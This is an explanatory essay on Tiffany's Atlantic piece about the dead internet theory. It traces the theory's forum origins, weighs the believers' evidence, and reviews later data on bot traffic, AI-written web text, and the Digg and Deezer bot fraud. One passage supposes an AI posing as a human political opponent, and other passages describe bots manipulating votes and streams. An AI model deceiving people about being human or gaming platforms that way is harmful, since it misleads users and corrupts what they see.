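# Kaitlyn Tiffany's 2021 Atlantic Essay on the Dead Internet Theory

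## The forum theory that Tiffany reported on

"Maybe You Missed It, but the Internet 'Died' Five Years Ago" is an essay by Kaitlyn Tiffany, a staff writer on internet culture at the American magazine The Atlantic, which published it on 31 August 2021. It discusses the dead internet theory, a conspiracy theory from anonymous web forums. Believers held that the internet "died" around 2016, that programs and machine-made content had since replaced most of the people on it, and that governments and companies had done this on purpose. Tiffany rejected the theory but thought its believers had noticed something real.

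The essay has a second headline, "The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True", so it can look like two articles in a bibliography. The Social Science Research Council, an American research body, used the second headline when it listed the essay on 2 September 2021. Two weeks later, the Boing Boing blog post *The weird new conspiracy theory that the Internet has been dead* (2021) used the first and described the essay as part of a running Atlantic series on conspiracy thinking in America. Sources also differ slightly on the essay's date. Wikipedia's *Dead Internet theory* gives September 2021, but Know Your Meme's *Dead Internet Theory*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, gives 31 August, and the essay's web address contains "2021/08".

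Tiffany (2021) opened *The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True* with a Twitter search for "i hate texting". Several accounts with similar names and pictures had posted nearly the same joke. One hated texting and wanted to hold someone's hand (16,000 likes), another wanted the person to come live with them (nearly 33,000), and a third wanted a kiss (more than 48,000). Some Twitter users cited these accounts as possible evidence for the theory.

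A bot is a program that acts online without a person directing each step. Some bots run social media accounts, but many others never post anything. A search engine's crawler, for instance, only reads pages to index them. Bot traffic is the share of website visits or requests that programs make, and it does not measure who wrote the content. A crawler adds to bot traffic when it loads human-written pages, while a person who pastes machine-written text into a forum does not. AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that a machine-learning model produced. Engagement means likes, views, shares and comments, which platforms count and use to decide what to show.

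The texting tweets certainly got engagement, but they could have come from a bot filling in a template, one person running all the accounts, or several people copying a joke that worked. The like counts alone would not distinguish these cases.

### From an anonymous post to Agora Road

The usual history of the theory starts with an anonymous post from 16 September 2019. Know Your Meme places it on either 4chan or Wizardchan, two image boards where people post pictures and text, mostly anonymously. Wikipedia leans towards Wizardchan, though its editors have asked for a better source. On 25 September 2020, someone put the text on /x/, 4chan's board for the paranormal, and asked what others thought of it. It drew more than 330 replies within days. On 5 January 2021, a user named IlluminatiPirate started a thread titled "Dead Internet Theory: Most of the Internet is Fake" on the forum Agora Road's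 Macintosh Cafe, sharing the earlier post and adding a rough timeline with 2017 as the turning point.

The steps of 2020 and 2021 are well documented. An outside archive, 4plebs, holds the /x/ thread. Tiffany came across the Agora Road thread in January 2021, when it was new, and Fortune (2025) reported its view count more than four years later. The 2019 step is partly an inference. Later copies preserve the post's words, but Know Your Meme could not determine which board it came from and says only that the theory "seemingly" stems from it. IlluminatiPirate claimed to be building on earlier posts from Agora Road and Wizardchan, which makes Wizardchan slightly more likely, but the claim comes from one pseudonymous user.

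Other accounts date the theory's origin later. Live Science's *What is the dead internet theory?* says the theory apparently first appeared in the Agora Road thread, but the archived 4chan thread contradicts this. The Spectator's *The internet is dying and so are we* dates the theory's arrival on /x/ to 2020, in line with Know Your Meme.

IlluminatiPirate reused older text, so it is easy to misattribute lines from the thread. Futurism's *Creepy Conspiracy Theory Claims the Internet “Died” Years Ago* quotes IlluminatiPirate on seeing the same threads and replies return year after year. Know Your Meme attributes that complaint to the anonymous writer of 2019, and credits IlluminatiPirate with the timeline and the theory's best-known accusation, against the US government. If Know Your Meme is right, the thread Tiffany found had at least two authors. The earlier one already suspected "the government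 and those in power", in Know Your Meme's paraphrase, and IlluminatiPirate specified the US government.

The post's 330 replies on /x/ show that it interested people, but not how many of them believed it. Users of /x/ trade ghost stories as well as conspiracy theories, and the SCP Foundation, a large collaborative fiction project about a secret organisation, began there in 2007. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, compares the dead internet theory to a mix of collaborative "creepypasta", an internet urban legend that people write to amuse and scare each other, and a conspiracy theory that some sincerely believe.

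### What the believers claimed

Believers in the theory say that the internet was full of people in 2007 and earlier. Today's internet is enormous, but to them it feels "empty and devoid of people" and "entirely sterile", like a "hot air balloon with nothing inside". They say that regulars have disappeared without a word, old threads reappear with the same replies, and new fiction all follows one template. Each of these changes has an ordinary explanation, but to believers the shift seems to date from about 2016 or 2017, and a single cause would explain all of it. They think programs now make most of the content and other programs reply to it. In their view, this benefits companies that want customers and governments that want a public they can steer. They add that a reader on an anonymous forum can't prove that anyone else there is human.

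That last step is the hardest to dismiss. *The Dead Internet Theory* (Fitch, 2024), a student essay, makes the same point about anonymity and gives r/SubSimulatorGPT2 as an example of how well bots can pass as human. In this section of the discussion site Reddit, bots posted and replied to each other as if they were separate people. They ran on GPT-2, an early large language model, which is a model trained on large amounts of text that can write fluent prose. The example makes the believers' picture easier to imagine, but it doesn't support their date, because GPT-2 came out in 2019 and the supposed takeover was complete by early 2017.

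The New Atlantis suggests that the theory also gives believers an explanation for why the interesting users get banned, why internet culture has gone stale, why the worst influencers rise to the top and why online arguments follow such uniform cycles. This breadth is a good part of the theory's appeal, but it is also a weakness. If a banned friend, a bad novel and a repetitive argument all count as confirmation, the theory does not rule out very much.

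The theory combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The displacement claim is that automated activity has replaced most human activity online. The conspiracy claim is that governments and companies arranged this to control people. Spammers and advertisers could fill the internet with bots, each for their own profit, with nobody in charge. Or a government could run a secret bot campaign on an internet where people still did most of the talking. Testing the displacement claim requires measuring how much activity is automated, after deciding whether to count visits, accounts, posts or likes. Showing that there was a conspiracy requires documents, payments or witnesses.

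IlluminatiPirate got from one claim to the other without any of these. After describing the emptied internet, the thread continues: "I think it's entirely obvious what I'm subtly suggesting here given this setup." It then accuses the US government of engaging in an "artificial intelligence powered gaslighting of the entire world population". The thread calls this inference obvious but supports it only with a motive, and even the motive is unsettled. In Tiffany's summary, which Boing Boing reproduced, influencers on corporate payrolls may be helping, the companies are "in cahoots with" the government, and the purpose is both to control thought and to sell things. In Fitch's version, the companies act at the government's demand.

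Boing Boing's writer thought the theory absurd but found the part about selling close to the truth. The writer saw no need for a plot, because companies eager for sales were doing it openly. This is more or less the mildest form of the displacement claim, without the conspiracy claim.

The Spectator describes the theory as a prediction that the internet "will eventually become" devoid of genuine human activity, but the 2021 thread claimed that the internet had already died four or five years earlier. People who say that the theory has been "coming true" are usually defending the prediction, which could come true in 2025 or 2030 without making the claim about 2016 any more accurate.

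### The evidence in the post

Know Your Meme lists most of what the anonymous writer offered. IlluminatiPirate's thread also cited journalist Max Read's 2018 New York magazine article on how much of the internet is fake.

| What believers offered | Kind of evidence | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan threads from 2015 that returned in 2016 and later with the same text, pictures and replies | Personal observation, which archives could confirm | People or simple scripts reposting old material |
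| Acquaintances who vanished from the web without a goodbye | Personal memory | People leave, or change their usernames |
| Successive 4chan memes (Raptor Jesus, Bachelor Frog, Pepe) that seemed to be one growing "entity" | Reading a pattern into a sequence | Users imitate and vary each other's jokes |
| "Algorithm fiction" that follows one template | A judgment of taste | Publishers and writers repeat what sells |
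| YouTubers, politicians and actors who might be computer graphics or deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) | Speculation | They are real people |
| Threads that appeared on a phone but not on a computer, or the reverse | A technical anecdote, which others could have tested | Separate mobile versions, or outdated saved copies |
| Read's article in New York magazine | Published journalism | None needed; the dispute is over what it supports |

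The recycled threads are the best first-hand evidence because other people could check them. A believer could compare the replies in a 2015 thread with those in its apparent 2016 copy, line by line. A perfect match would show that a person or program had copied the conversation, and frequent copying would lend the displacement claim some support. But copying doesn't require artificial intelligence. A machine that writes its own posts would produce new wording, so word-for-word repetition, if anything, suggests a much cruder method.

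By contrast, the writer's claim that acquaintances had vanished could hardly be checked, because on a board without names, a user who quit looks exactly like one who stayed but stopped using a familiar phrase. The writer also offered no comparison, such as how many regulars left in an ordinary year before 2016.

The points about fiction and memes are complaints about quality, and they may well be fair. But people wrote to formulas long before software did, so a reader can infer little from sterile writing about who or what produced it. On deepfakes, the writer claimed only that some public figures could be artificial. This is a suspicion, and the writer needed to identify at least one case to turn it into evidence.

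Read's article is the most solid source in the thread because a professional reporter wrote it for publication and anyone could look it up. It deals with online fakery in general, so it bears on the displacement claim but not on the conspiracy claim.

Know Your Meme says the Agora Road thread includes an image of someone on 4chan using ChatGPT to fabricate a reply. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, almost two years after IlluminatiPirate started the thread and more than a year after Tiffany's essay, so ChatGPT cannot have helped persuade readers in 2021. Either a participant added the image later, or it shows an earlier program misidentified as ChatGPT.

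### How far it had spread by August 2021

Tiffany wrote that in the months after January 2021, the Agora Road thread became the "ur-text" for people interested in the theory, meaning the source that other versions go back to. The label fits the thread's influence better than its age, since much of its material was second-hand. According to Wikipedia, which cites her essay, the theory then spread on YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?* quotes a passage in which she attributed the growing audience to talk among sincere believers, trolls and "idly curious lovers of chitchat".

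The theory's audience was probably still small by later standards. Know Your Meme's account of the theory going viral begins with The Atlantic's essay. It next lists the YouTube channel All Time, which posted three videos on the subject between September 2021 and February 2022 and collected over 1.8 million views.

The original thread never came close to that. Fortune reported over 363,000 views in October 2025, an average of roughly 6,400 a month since IlluminatiPirate started the thread. Most people seem to have learned of the theory from someone else's account of it. Fortune's total does not separate views before Tiffany's essay from those after it, so it cannot show what share of the thread's readers came because of her. The total also does not establish how many people read the thread, since crawlers load forum pages too.

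## What Tiffany argued

### The texting tweets

The three accounts behind the "i hate texting" tweets had similar profile pictures. @f41rygf and @itspureluv used a pink orb, and @pixyIuvr used a glowing heart. Tiffany noticed that the verbs, the "girlish" usernames and the colours varied slightly, but each tweet expressed the same idea, that the writer is a person with a crush in the age of smartphones.

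The example shows that nearly identical posts could each do very well. The three tweets together collected about 97,000 likes, and the one about a kiss got three times as many as the one about holding hands. Anyone who ran such an account could use these numbers to choose which version to copy next, which is reason enough to post similar tweets, whether a person or a program does the copying.

It doesn't show which of them did. To find out, an investigator would want to know when each account was created, whether it posted at all hours, whether one person had registered several of them, and what happened when someone replied. None of this appears in the tweets. The usernames are ambiguous too. @pixyIuvr seems to have a capital I where a reader expects a lowercase L. A spammer might do this to imitate an existing account, but a teenager might also do it because the name was already taken.

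The tweets were also found by searching for "i hate texting", which returns tweets containing that phrase. Some of their similarity was therefore guaranteed, and the results can't show how common such tweets were on Twitter. But Tiffany presented them as something believers pointed to, not as her own proof. Her argument needs only the claim that repetition was rewarded, which mostly holds whoever wrote the tweets. The argument would be weaker if bots had also supplied the likes, because the like counts would then overstate how much real readers enjoyed the repetition.

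### Her verdict

Tiffany thought the idea of a government plot was ridiculous, and she mostly summarised it deadpan. In the passage that Boing Boing reproduced, the plotters' intention is "of course, to control our thoughts and get us to purchase stuff." Believers had offered no documents or witnesses, so she had little to rebut.

Tiffany was kinder about the rest of the theory. The Week quotes her as writing that, unlike many online conspiracy theories, this one "has a morsel of truth to it". The Swaddle's *What the ‘Dead Internet Theory’ Predicted About the Future of Digital Life* reports that she described other conspiracy theorists as boring, gullible or "motivated by odd politics" before writing that "the dead-internet people kind of have a point".

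Both concessions go further than the headline "Wrong but Feels True". A theory can feel true and be entirely false, but people who "have a point" are right about something, however small. Editors usually choose a magazine's headlines, so the body of the essay is a better guide to Tiffany's opinion.

She also quoted Caroline Busta, who similarly dismissed a lot of the forum post as "paranoid fantasy" but agreed with its "overarching idea". According to Do Not Research's *Artist Profile*, Busta had been an associate editor at the art magazine Artforum in New York and then editor-in-chief of Texte zur Kunst in Berlin. She later created the media platform New Models with Lil Internet, an artist and music producer. Her background made her well placed to describe how online culture had changed, but it gave her no special knowledge of how many accounts were bots. It is also unclear whether "overarching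 idea" meant the displacement claim or only that something had made internet culture lifeless.

The "morsel of truth" has the same problem, and writers who took up the essay found different morsels. Boing Boing's was open commercial manipulation. Futurism's was that algorithms and a handful of companies decide what people see, which takes them further from "organic" experiences, although "actual people" still made much of the content "for now". The Swaddle also expected AI-generated content to multiply, but it focused mainly on what the internet does to its human users, and asked at what point they become indistinguishable from bots. A reader could accept all three ideas and still think that people wrote most of what was online in 2021.

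Part of the vagueness comes from the essay's comic tone. Tiffany asks whether the texting tweets are relatable and answers, "Yes, it sure is!" She calls the theory "a wild idea" and offers to explain it. The jokes let her enjoy the theory and sympathise with its believers without endorsing it, but they also make it hard to tell whether her "kind of" concedes a little or a lot.

A comic treatment of a conspiracy theory risks bringing it a larger audience. Boing Boing's writer did not seem worried about this, and found the theory so absurd that it prompted nostalgia for a time when conspiracy theories seemed confined to a few fringe communities and did no real damage. Tiffany told readers early on that the idea was far-fetched, which many videos about conspiracy theories don't do.

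The forum thread is a small piece of evidence against the theory. It is rude and eccentric, people argued about it for months, and it hardly reads like the product of a "sterile" internet. But this counts only against the most extreme version, in which the reader is the last human online, because a person like IlluminatiPirate could still post on an internet that was 90% bots.

### People who act like bots

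Tiffany's most original claim, which The Swaddle quotes at length, was that the big platforms encourage users to repeat "the same conversations and arcs of feeling and cycles of outrage". They do this so much, she wrote, that people "may find themselves acting like bots" and react quickly and predictably to posts that someone probably wrote to provoke them.

Platforms generally give more prominence to posts that get engagement. Users see which posts succeed, and those who want attention make more of the same. Readers recognize the kind of post and react as they did before, which takes only a second if the reaction is a like or an angry reply. The platform counts these reactions as engagement, so it has a reason to promote the next copy too. Software ranks the posts, but people can write all the posts and replies, and nobody has to plan the outcome.

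The texting tweets are a cheerful example of this. The Swaddle gives a less cheerful one, citing the journalist Charlie Warzel on how Twitter's trending topics can make a random event look significant and get millions of people talking about it. Someone who opened Twitter at that moment would find strangers all making the same few remarks, much as they would during a coordinated bot campaign.

This is a serious problem for believers in the theory, because much of their evidence was a feeling that the internet had become repetitive and empty. If Tiffany is right, an internet full of real people could produce the same feeling, so it is weak evidence that the people have gone.

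Suppose, for illustration, that a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that bots have replaced most people online. The reader also thinks that a stale, repetitive feed is 90% likely if this has happened and 30% likely if it hasn't. By the rules of probability, seeing a stale feed should raise the reader's estimate from 10% to 25%. But if platforms' rewards make a stale feed 80% likely even when everyone is human, the same feed should raise the estimate only to about 11%.

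Tiffany took away a reason to believe the displacement claim, but she didn't show that it was false, because bots and bored, predictable people can share a platform. Her explanation also suggests why bots might do well there, since a crude script is hard to spot when people write to the same formula.

She also did not test the main mechanism. The texting tweets don't show whether people repeated each other more in 2021 than in 2011, or whether engagement counts were the cause. People passed around catchphrases and chain letters long before posts had like counts. A proper test would compare how varied posts are on a site that ranks them by engagement and on a similar site that shows them chronologically, or follow one site as it switched from one system to the other.

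A defender of Tiffany could reply that platforms display the counts publicly, and it would be odd if people who wanted attention ignored them. She also claimed only that people "may" find themselves acting like bots. This seems right, although such a modest claim is hard to refute. We can't tell from her essay how much of the sameness platforms are responsible for.

Another worry about her comparison is that if a person's replies are as automatic as a program's, it seems unimportant which of them wrote a reply. The Prindle Institute (2025), which publishes essays on ethics, gives a good example of why it can matter. In its example, someone argues about politics online for days and lies awake, appalled that anyone could hold such a view. If the opponent is an AI that takes the opposite side against everyone, this person has a false belief about a human being who doesn't exist, and has wasted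 a good deal of anger. The essay compares this to "getting mad at a toaster for toasting bread".

Tiffany's claim is compatible with this, because she said only that people act like bots. A person who has posted the same angry reply all week can still get bored and stop, or change their mind. Her complaint about platforms also depends on this difference between people and bots, since predictable behaviour is a loss only when it comes from someone who could have said something interesting.

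### A judgment of fact or of mood

The headline makes two kinds of judgment, of which "wrong" is the factual one. That word clearly applies to the conspiracy claim, but how far it applies to the displacement claim, where Tiffany made her concessions, is less clear. She cited Max Read's article and a report on bot traffic, but bot traffic doesn't measure how much content bots write. Her evidence leaves the displacement claim unproven but doesn't show that it is false.

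The words "feels true" in the headline describe a mood. A Forbes article quoted in The Week separates mood from fact more explicitly, saying that the theory may not reflect the average browsing experience but does describe "the feeling of boredom and alienation that can accompany it". The article also says that bots mostly repost what people have made and follow the lead of influencers. If so, much of the sameness that believers blamed on machines started with people, as Tiffany's explanation would suggest.

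People can sincerely feel that the internet has got worse and still be wrong about why, since the feeling may be older than the events blamed for it. The politics blog Outside the Beltway quotes someone who replied to the writer Kyle Chayka's nostalgia for an earlier internet by pointing out that people at that time already missed a still earlier one. A 2015 headline read "The Modern Internet Sucks. Bring Back Geocities", referring to a service that hosted amateur web pages in the 1990s. The person replying to Chayka compared this to Saturday Night Live, an American comedy show that people have regularly declared "Saturday Night Dead" since it began in 1975.

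A takeover in 2016 can't explain a headline complaining about the internet in 2015, which is a problem for believers in the theory. Tiffany's account fits the date better, because platforms were already counting and rewarding engagement in 2015, so people might well have been complaining by then.

The comparison with Saturday Night Live is harder for her to answer. If every generation of viewers thinks the show used to be funnier, perhaps every generation of users thinks the internet used to be better, and the feeling comes more from them than from changes in the platforms. Nostalgia probably does explain some of that feeling. But it doesn't explain why three almost identical tweets got tens of thousands of likes between them, which anyone could see without remembering the internet of 2007.

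Other writers have also rejected a claim about the internet while sharing the mood behind it. In *Has the Internet Reached Peak Clickability?*, the critic Ted Gioia quotes the essayist Sam Kriss's prediction that people will soon remember the internet as "a brief dumb enthusiasm", like phrenology. Gioia calls this "pure delusion", then immediately adds a "But". This kind of verdict is attractive because the writer risks very little, having rejected the claim if it fails and seen something in it if it comes true. Tiffany avoids most of this criticism because she also said what the believers had noticed and offered a cause for it.

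### What depended on the technology of 2021

Tiffany attributes the feeling that the internet is dead to platforms that reward engagement and people who want it, not to any particular technology. Such platforms and people existed well before large language models could write convincing posts.

The comparison with bots is more dated. In 2021, acting like a bot meant being repetitive and predictable, because most social media bots were. Political bots in the 2016 and 2020 American elections largely spread messages that people had written. Bots that run on large language models can write new replies to a stranger's argument and keep going for as long as the stranger does. Alex Hern of The Guardian, quoted in The Week, said that the internet felt dead in 2021 because people's growing skill at manipulating algorithms was pushing them to act like robots, but that by 2024 "the robots are posting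 like people".

Tiffany's confidence that people still did most of the posting also reflected when she was writing. In 2023, The New Atlantis called the theory "fun, but it's not true, at least not yet". In September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he had never taken the theory very seriously but that there now seemed to be "really a lot of LLM-run Twitter accounts", meaning accounts run by large language models, as Fortune reported. Altman knows far more than most people about what these models can do, but his post gave only his impression and didn't include a count of such accounts.

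Tiffany's point about people still applies to impressions like his. If the reader in the invented example above started at 50% instead of 10%, because good text generators are now cheap and easy to get, a stale feed would raise the estimate only to about 53%. Better bots are a reason to start with a higher estimate, but a dull feed is still poor evidence that bots wrote it.

A varied feed is now also weaker evidence that people wrote the posts. Anyone running the "i hate texting" accounts today could ask a language model for a thousand differently worded tweets about having a crush. Tiffany found her example by searching for a repeated phrase, a method that would miss nearly all of these tweets.

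## The evidence on bots, generated content and a hidden plan

The displacement claim looks stronger or weaker depending on what one counts. Suppose a spammer's software loads web pages 10,000 times, publishes 500 articles and runs 20 accounts, but only three people see any of the results. The software has added a lot to bot traffic, a fair amount to published content and a little to the number of fake accounts, but it has hardly changed what people see. Arguments about the dead internet theory often apply a figure for one of these four quantities, usually traffic, to the other three.

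### What the numbers showed in 2021

The traffic report that Tiffany cited came from the security company Imperva. It covered 16.7 billion visits to 100,000 website domains in 2016, and Imperva attributed 52% of the visits to bots. The year closely matches the believers' date. But bot traffic doesn't show who wrote the content, and bots can outnumber people on little-read sites because so few people visit them.

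The year 2016 was probably not a turning point either. In his 2018 article, Max Read wrote that studies generally found, year after year, that less than 60% of web traffic was human, and that in some years some researchers found that most of it came from bots.

Read's best-known example was YouTube, where for a time in 2013 half of the traffic was bots pretending to be people, and employees feared an event they called "the Inversion". A filter that separates fake views from real ones, as YouTube's had to, may learn what a normal view looks like from the views it receives. Once most of those are fake, it could start accepting bots as normal and rejecting people. In an interview, Spokane Public Radio's *How Much of the Internet Is Fake?* (2018), Read also used the word more broadly, for a point at which people themselves start to find real things fake and fake things convincing.

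YouTube employees' fear of the Inversion doesn't show that it happened. The bots they worried about were also fake viewers, and people could still have made the videos those bots watched.

### Traffic since then

Imperva's recent figures are close to its 2016 figure. Its *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) attributes 53% of web traffic in 2025 and 51% in 2024 to bots. Imperva's *2025 Bad Bot Report* (2025) describes the 2024 result as the first time "in a decade" that automated traffic had exceeded human traffic. This is consistent with the 2016 report if human traffic regained the lead after 2016 and lost it again in 2024, although the gap between those years is eight years, not ten.

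Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, reported a larger bot share in 2026. Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026) puts it at 57.5% of webpage requests in June, but a count of requests doesn't establish the whole theory, as the headline implies it does. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote in a post that bots had passed people "for the first time in the Internet's history" (reproduced in Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO*, 2026). Imperva's reports contradict him, since they show bot majorities in 2016, 2024 and 2025.

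Cloudflare's estimate of bots' share of traffic also varies by day and by country. It ranged from about 56% to 62% within a week, according to TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*. Hello Partner lists 92.8% for Gibraltar and 72.4% for Ireland. Ireland hosts many data centres, and a bot that runs in one presumably counts as Irish traffic, so the Irish figure is a poor measure of how people there spend their time online.

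The two companies' figures were much further apart in 2025, when Cloudflare's commonly quoted figure was about a third and Imperva's was about half. They see different websites, and as the analyst Rudy Yang told Osmonbekov, no provider has access to the whole web and there is no standard way to measure bots. The unit of counting probably matters too. Cloudflare's 2026 figure counts requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure. A person's browser then requests images, scripts and other files to display the page, while a simple scraper often requests only the HTML. Suppose bots make 57 of every 100 requests for HTML. If each person's browser requests two more files per page and the bots request none, bots make 57 of 186 requests, or 31%. The figures of about a third and 57% could therefore describe the same traffic.

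Growth in bot traffic alone probably doesn't explain the jump in Cloudflare's figures. Human Security, another security company, found that automated traffic grew by more than 23% in 2025 and human traffic by about 3%, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. At those rates, a bot share of one third would rise to only about 37% in a year, though bots may have grown faster in 2026.

Human Security's figures also show that human web traffic was still growing, but its share fell because bot traffic grew faster. Some of the new bot traffic comes from AI agents acting for people. Someone who might once have opened ten hotel pages to compare them can now ask an agent to do it, which replaces their visits with at least ten automated requests.

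### Published text

Counts of published text are closer to what the believers meant, and the AI-written share has risen sharply since 2021. *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, a study by the digital marketing agency Graphite, found that AI-written articles overtook human-written ones among new English-language articles in November 2024. Graphite has since replaced that study with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. The older study relied on one detector, a program that estimates from patterns in the wording whether a model wrote a text, and this detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT. When Graphite averaged three detectors instead, the AI share was 3.3 percentage points lower on average. That put AI-written and human-written articles at roughly a tie, with an AI share of 49.6% in early 2025, 50.9% at the end of that year and 49.9% in early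 2026.

Three research teams have measured a wider range of pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of new websites from the Internet Archive. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports the study's main result and the name of its detector. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, uses a sample of pages of all ages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same archive but covers every language.

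| Study | What it sampled | Share with AI text | Detectors and their errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 49.9% (mostly AI-written) | Three detectors; each wrongly flagged 1.4–1.8% of human articles and missed 0.1–2.0% of AI articles on average |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | About 35% (partly or fully) | Pangram v3, the best performer in the team's own tests |
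| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% | Open Pangram; flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, August 2026 | About 24% | Open Pangram and Binoculars; Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and missed 28% of AI-written English texts in one benchmark and 64% of non-English ones, and the team corrected for such errors |

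The estimates differ partly because of the age of the pages. A page from 2012 can stay online for decades, so the share of AI text is lower among all pages than among new ones. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35% of the July 2026 pages that carried a publication date after ChatGPT's release, which is similar to the result for new websites. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these are not a random selection, according to Pew Research Center's methodology for the study.

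The two Common Crawl studies are harder to reconcile. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI text in August 2026, over three times Pew's figure for the month before, although both teams used Open Pangram. Correcting for the detector's errors accounts for some of this. If a share *p* of pages contains AI text, and the detector catches a fraction *s* of those pages and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the others, then:

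flagged share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). With *s* at 72% and *f* at 1%, Pew's 10% becomes about 13%, still far below 32.8%. Visokay and colleagues used a version of this correction in which the error rates vary by type of page. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and they seem to have set the detector to flag pages more readily. The share for English pages could therefore be from about a tenth to a third.

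None of these studies finds a large AI majority. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), a 2022 report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. But the AI share is growing faster. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If AI wrote a steady half of new articles, the total share would rise more and more slowly, so the acceleration probably comes from other kinds of pages, or from people rewriting old pages with AI.

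Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a more accurate commercial detector, on 20,100 pages from 2019 to 2021, and it flagged two as AI-generated. The detector looks for the style of language models, so it could miss cruder programs that copied text or filled in templates. Common Crawl, the source of the pages, also leaves out many of the big social media platforms, where the believers spent much of their time. Still, if artificial intelligence had taken over the writing of the web by 2017, as the believers claimed, the detector should have flagged more than two of these pages.

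### Accounts

Outsiders can't easily count a platform's fake accounts, so the evidence on them comes mostly from individual incidents. Digg, a once-popular site where users post links and vote on them, relaunched in early 2026 and shut down its open beta in March. Chowdhry reports in *Digg* that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and brought in outside vendors, but could not keep up with bots that manipulated posts, comments and votes.

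A site like Digg was an easy target for bots because its old, well-known web address gave them plenty to gain and its new community had few real users to outnumber. The bans show that bots can ruin a small platform, but without the total number of accounts, we can't work out what share were bots on Digg, let alone on Facebook or Reddit. According to Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026), Digg, led by chief executive Justin Mezzell, had also failed to find product-market fit against established rivals, meaning that not enough people wanted what it offered.

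### What reaches people

AI text was less common on the pages people are more likely to see. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found that people wrote 86% of the articles that ranked in Google Search in June 2025 and AI generated 14%. Among articles in first place, the AI share was 7%. Graphite used the older detector, which has a false-positive rate of 4.2%, so the true AI shares may be closer to 10% and 3%. Visokay and colleagues found a similar pattern in how websites link to each other. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites and 11.6% of pages on the best connected, which include WordPress.org and the Internet Archive.

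Neither study measured clicks or covered social media feeds, where the feeling of a dead internet is probably strongest. The music streaming service Deezer has better data, because it labels AI tracks and counts both uploads and plays. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days they make up more than half of all uploads, but AI tracks draw only 1–3% of streams.

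Out of every 1,000 streams on Deezer, between 10 and 30 are of AI tracks. Up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically because someone used bots to play them and collect royalties. At that rate, real listeners account for between 1.5 and 4.5 of the 1,000 streams. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) puts fraud across the whole catalogue at 8%, which leaves about 920 genuine streams. AI music would then make up only 0.2% to 0.5% of genuine listening, even though it accounts for more than half of new uploads on some days.

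The fraudulent streams also come closest to the forum's idea of programs that make content for other programs. This happens on Deezer, but it accounts for at most about 2.5% of streams.

The contrast has other possible explanations. New uploads compete with decades of existing music, so even a day's human-made tracks would draw a small share of streams. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, and gives this as the reason so few people hear them. Many more people might hear them on a platform that recommended them freely. Taste may have little to do with it, because 97% of people in a survey for Deezer could not tell AI music from human music in a blind test. Deezer's labels seem reliable if it is right that its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones, but Deezer also sells the detector.

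### Evidence for a plan

Governments run covert campaigns online. In February 2018, American prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose employees had posed as Americans on social media. In 2022, Meta, which owns Facebook, removed a network of fake accounts that it linked to people associated with the US military. This makes IlluminatiPirate's suspicion of the US government a little less far-fetched.

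These campaigns are still poor evidence for the conspiracy claim, because rival governments with opposite aims were not carrying out one plan. The Russian campaign targeted Americans, while the accounts that Meta removed promoted American interests, mainly to people in Central Asia and the Middle East. The Russian company also paid people to write many of its posts, so part of its work wasn't automated.

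Investigators surely miss some campaigns, and a believer could argue that they catch only the careless ones. But the theory needs an operation large enough to produce most of the internet, with help from competing companies. Nobody has produced an invoice or leaked memo from such an operation, and no defector has come forward. Investigators and former employees exposed the Internet Research Agency, which was tiny by comparison.

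Money explains most of what the believers noticed, and different people profit from each part. Fraudsters play their own AI tracks to earn royalties. Spammers came to Digg because links from a trusted site can raise a page in Google's results. Mezzell, quoted by sdinfoserv in *Digg Relaunch Fails*, called this Digg's "Google link authority". Companies publish AI articles in the hope of getting search traffic cheaply, since a human writer could cost them hundreds of dollars. Fakery also earns advertising money. Privacy International's *Fakery and the internet* summarises a scheme from Read's article in which fraudsters sent fake traffic to imitations of well-known publishers' sites, which advertisers mistook for the originals.

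These motives also fit the timing and location of AI text better than a hidden plan does. AI text spread after ChatGPT made it cheap to produce, about six years after the internet supposedly died. Visokay and colleagues attribute 78.8% of the increase since late 2021 to the least connected sites, a group that includes small businesses such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. A government that wanted to control people's thoughts would have little reason to concentrate on sites like these.

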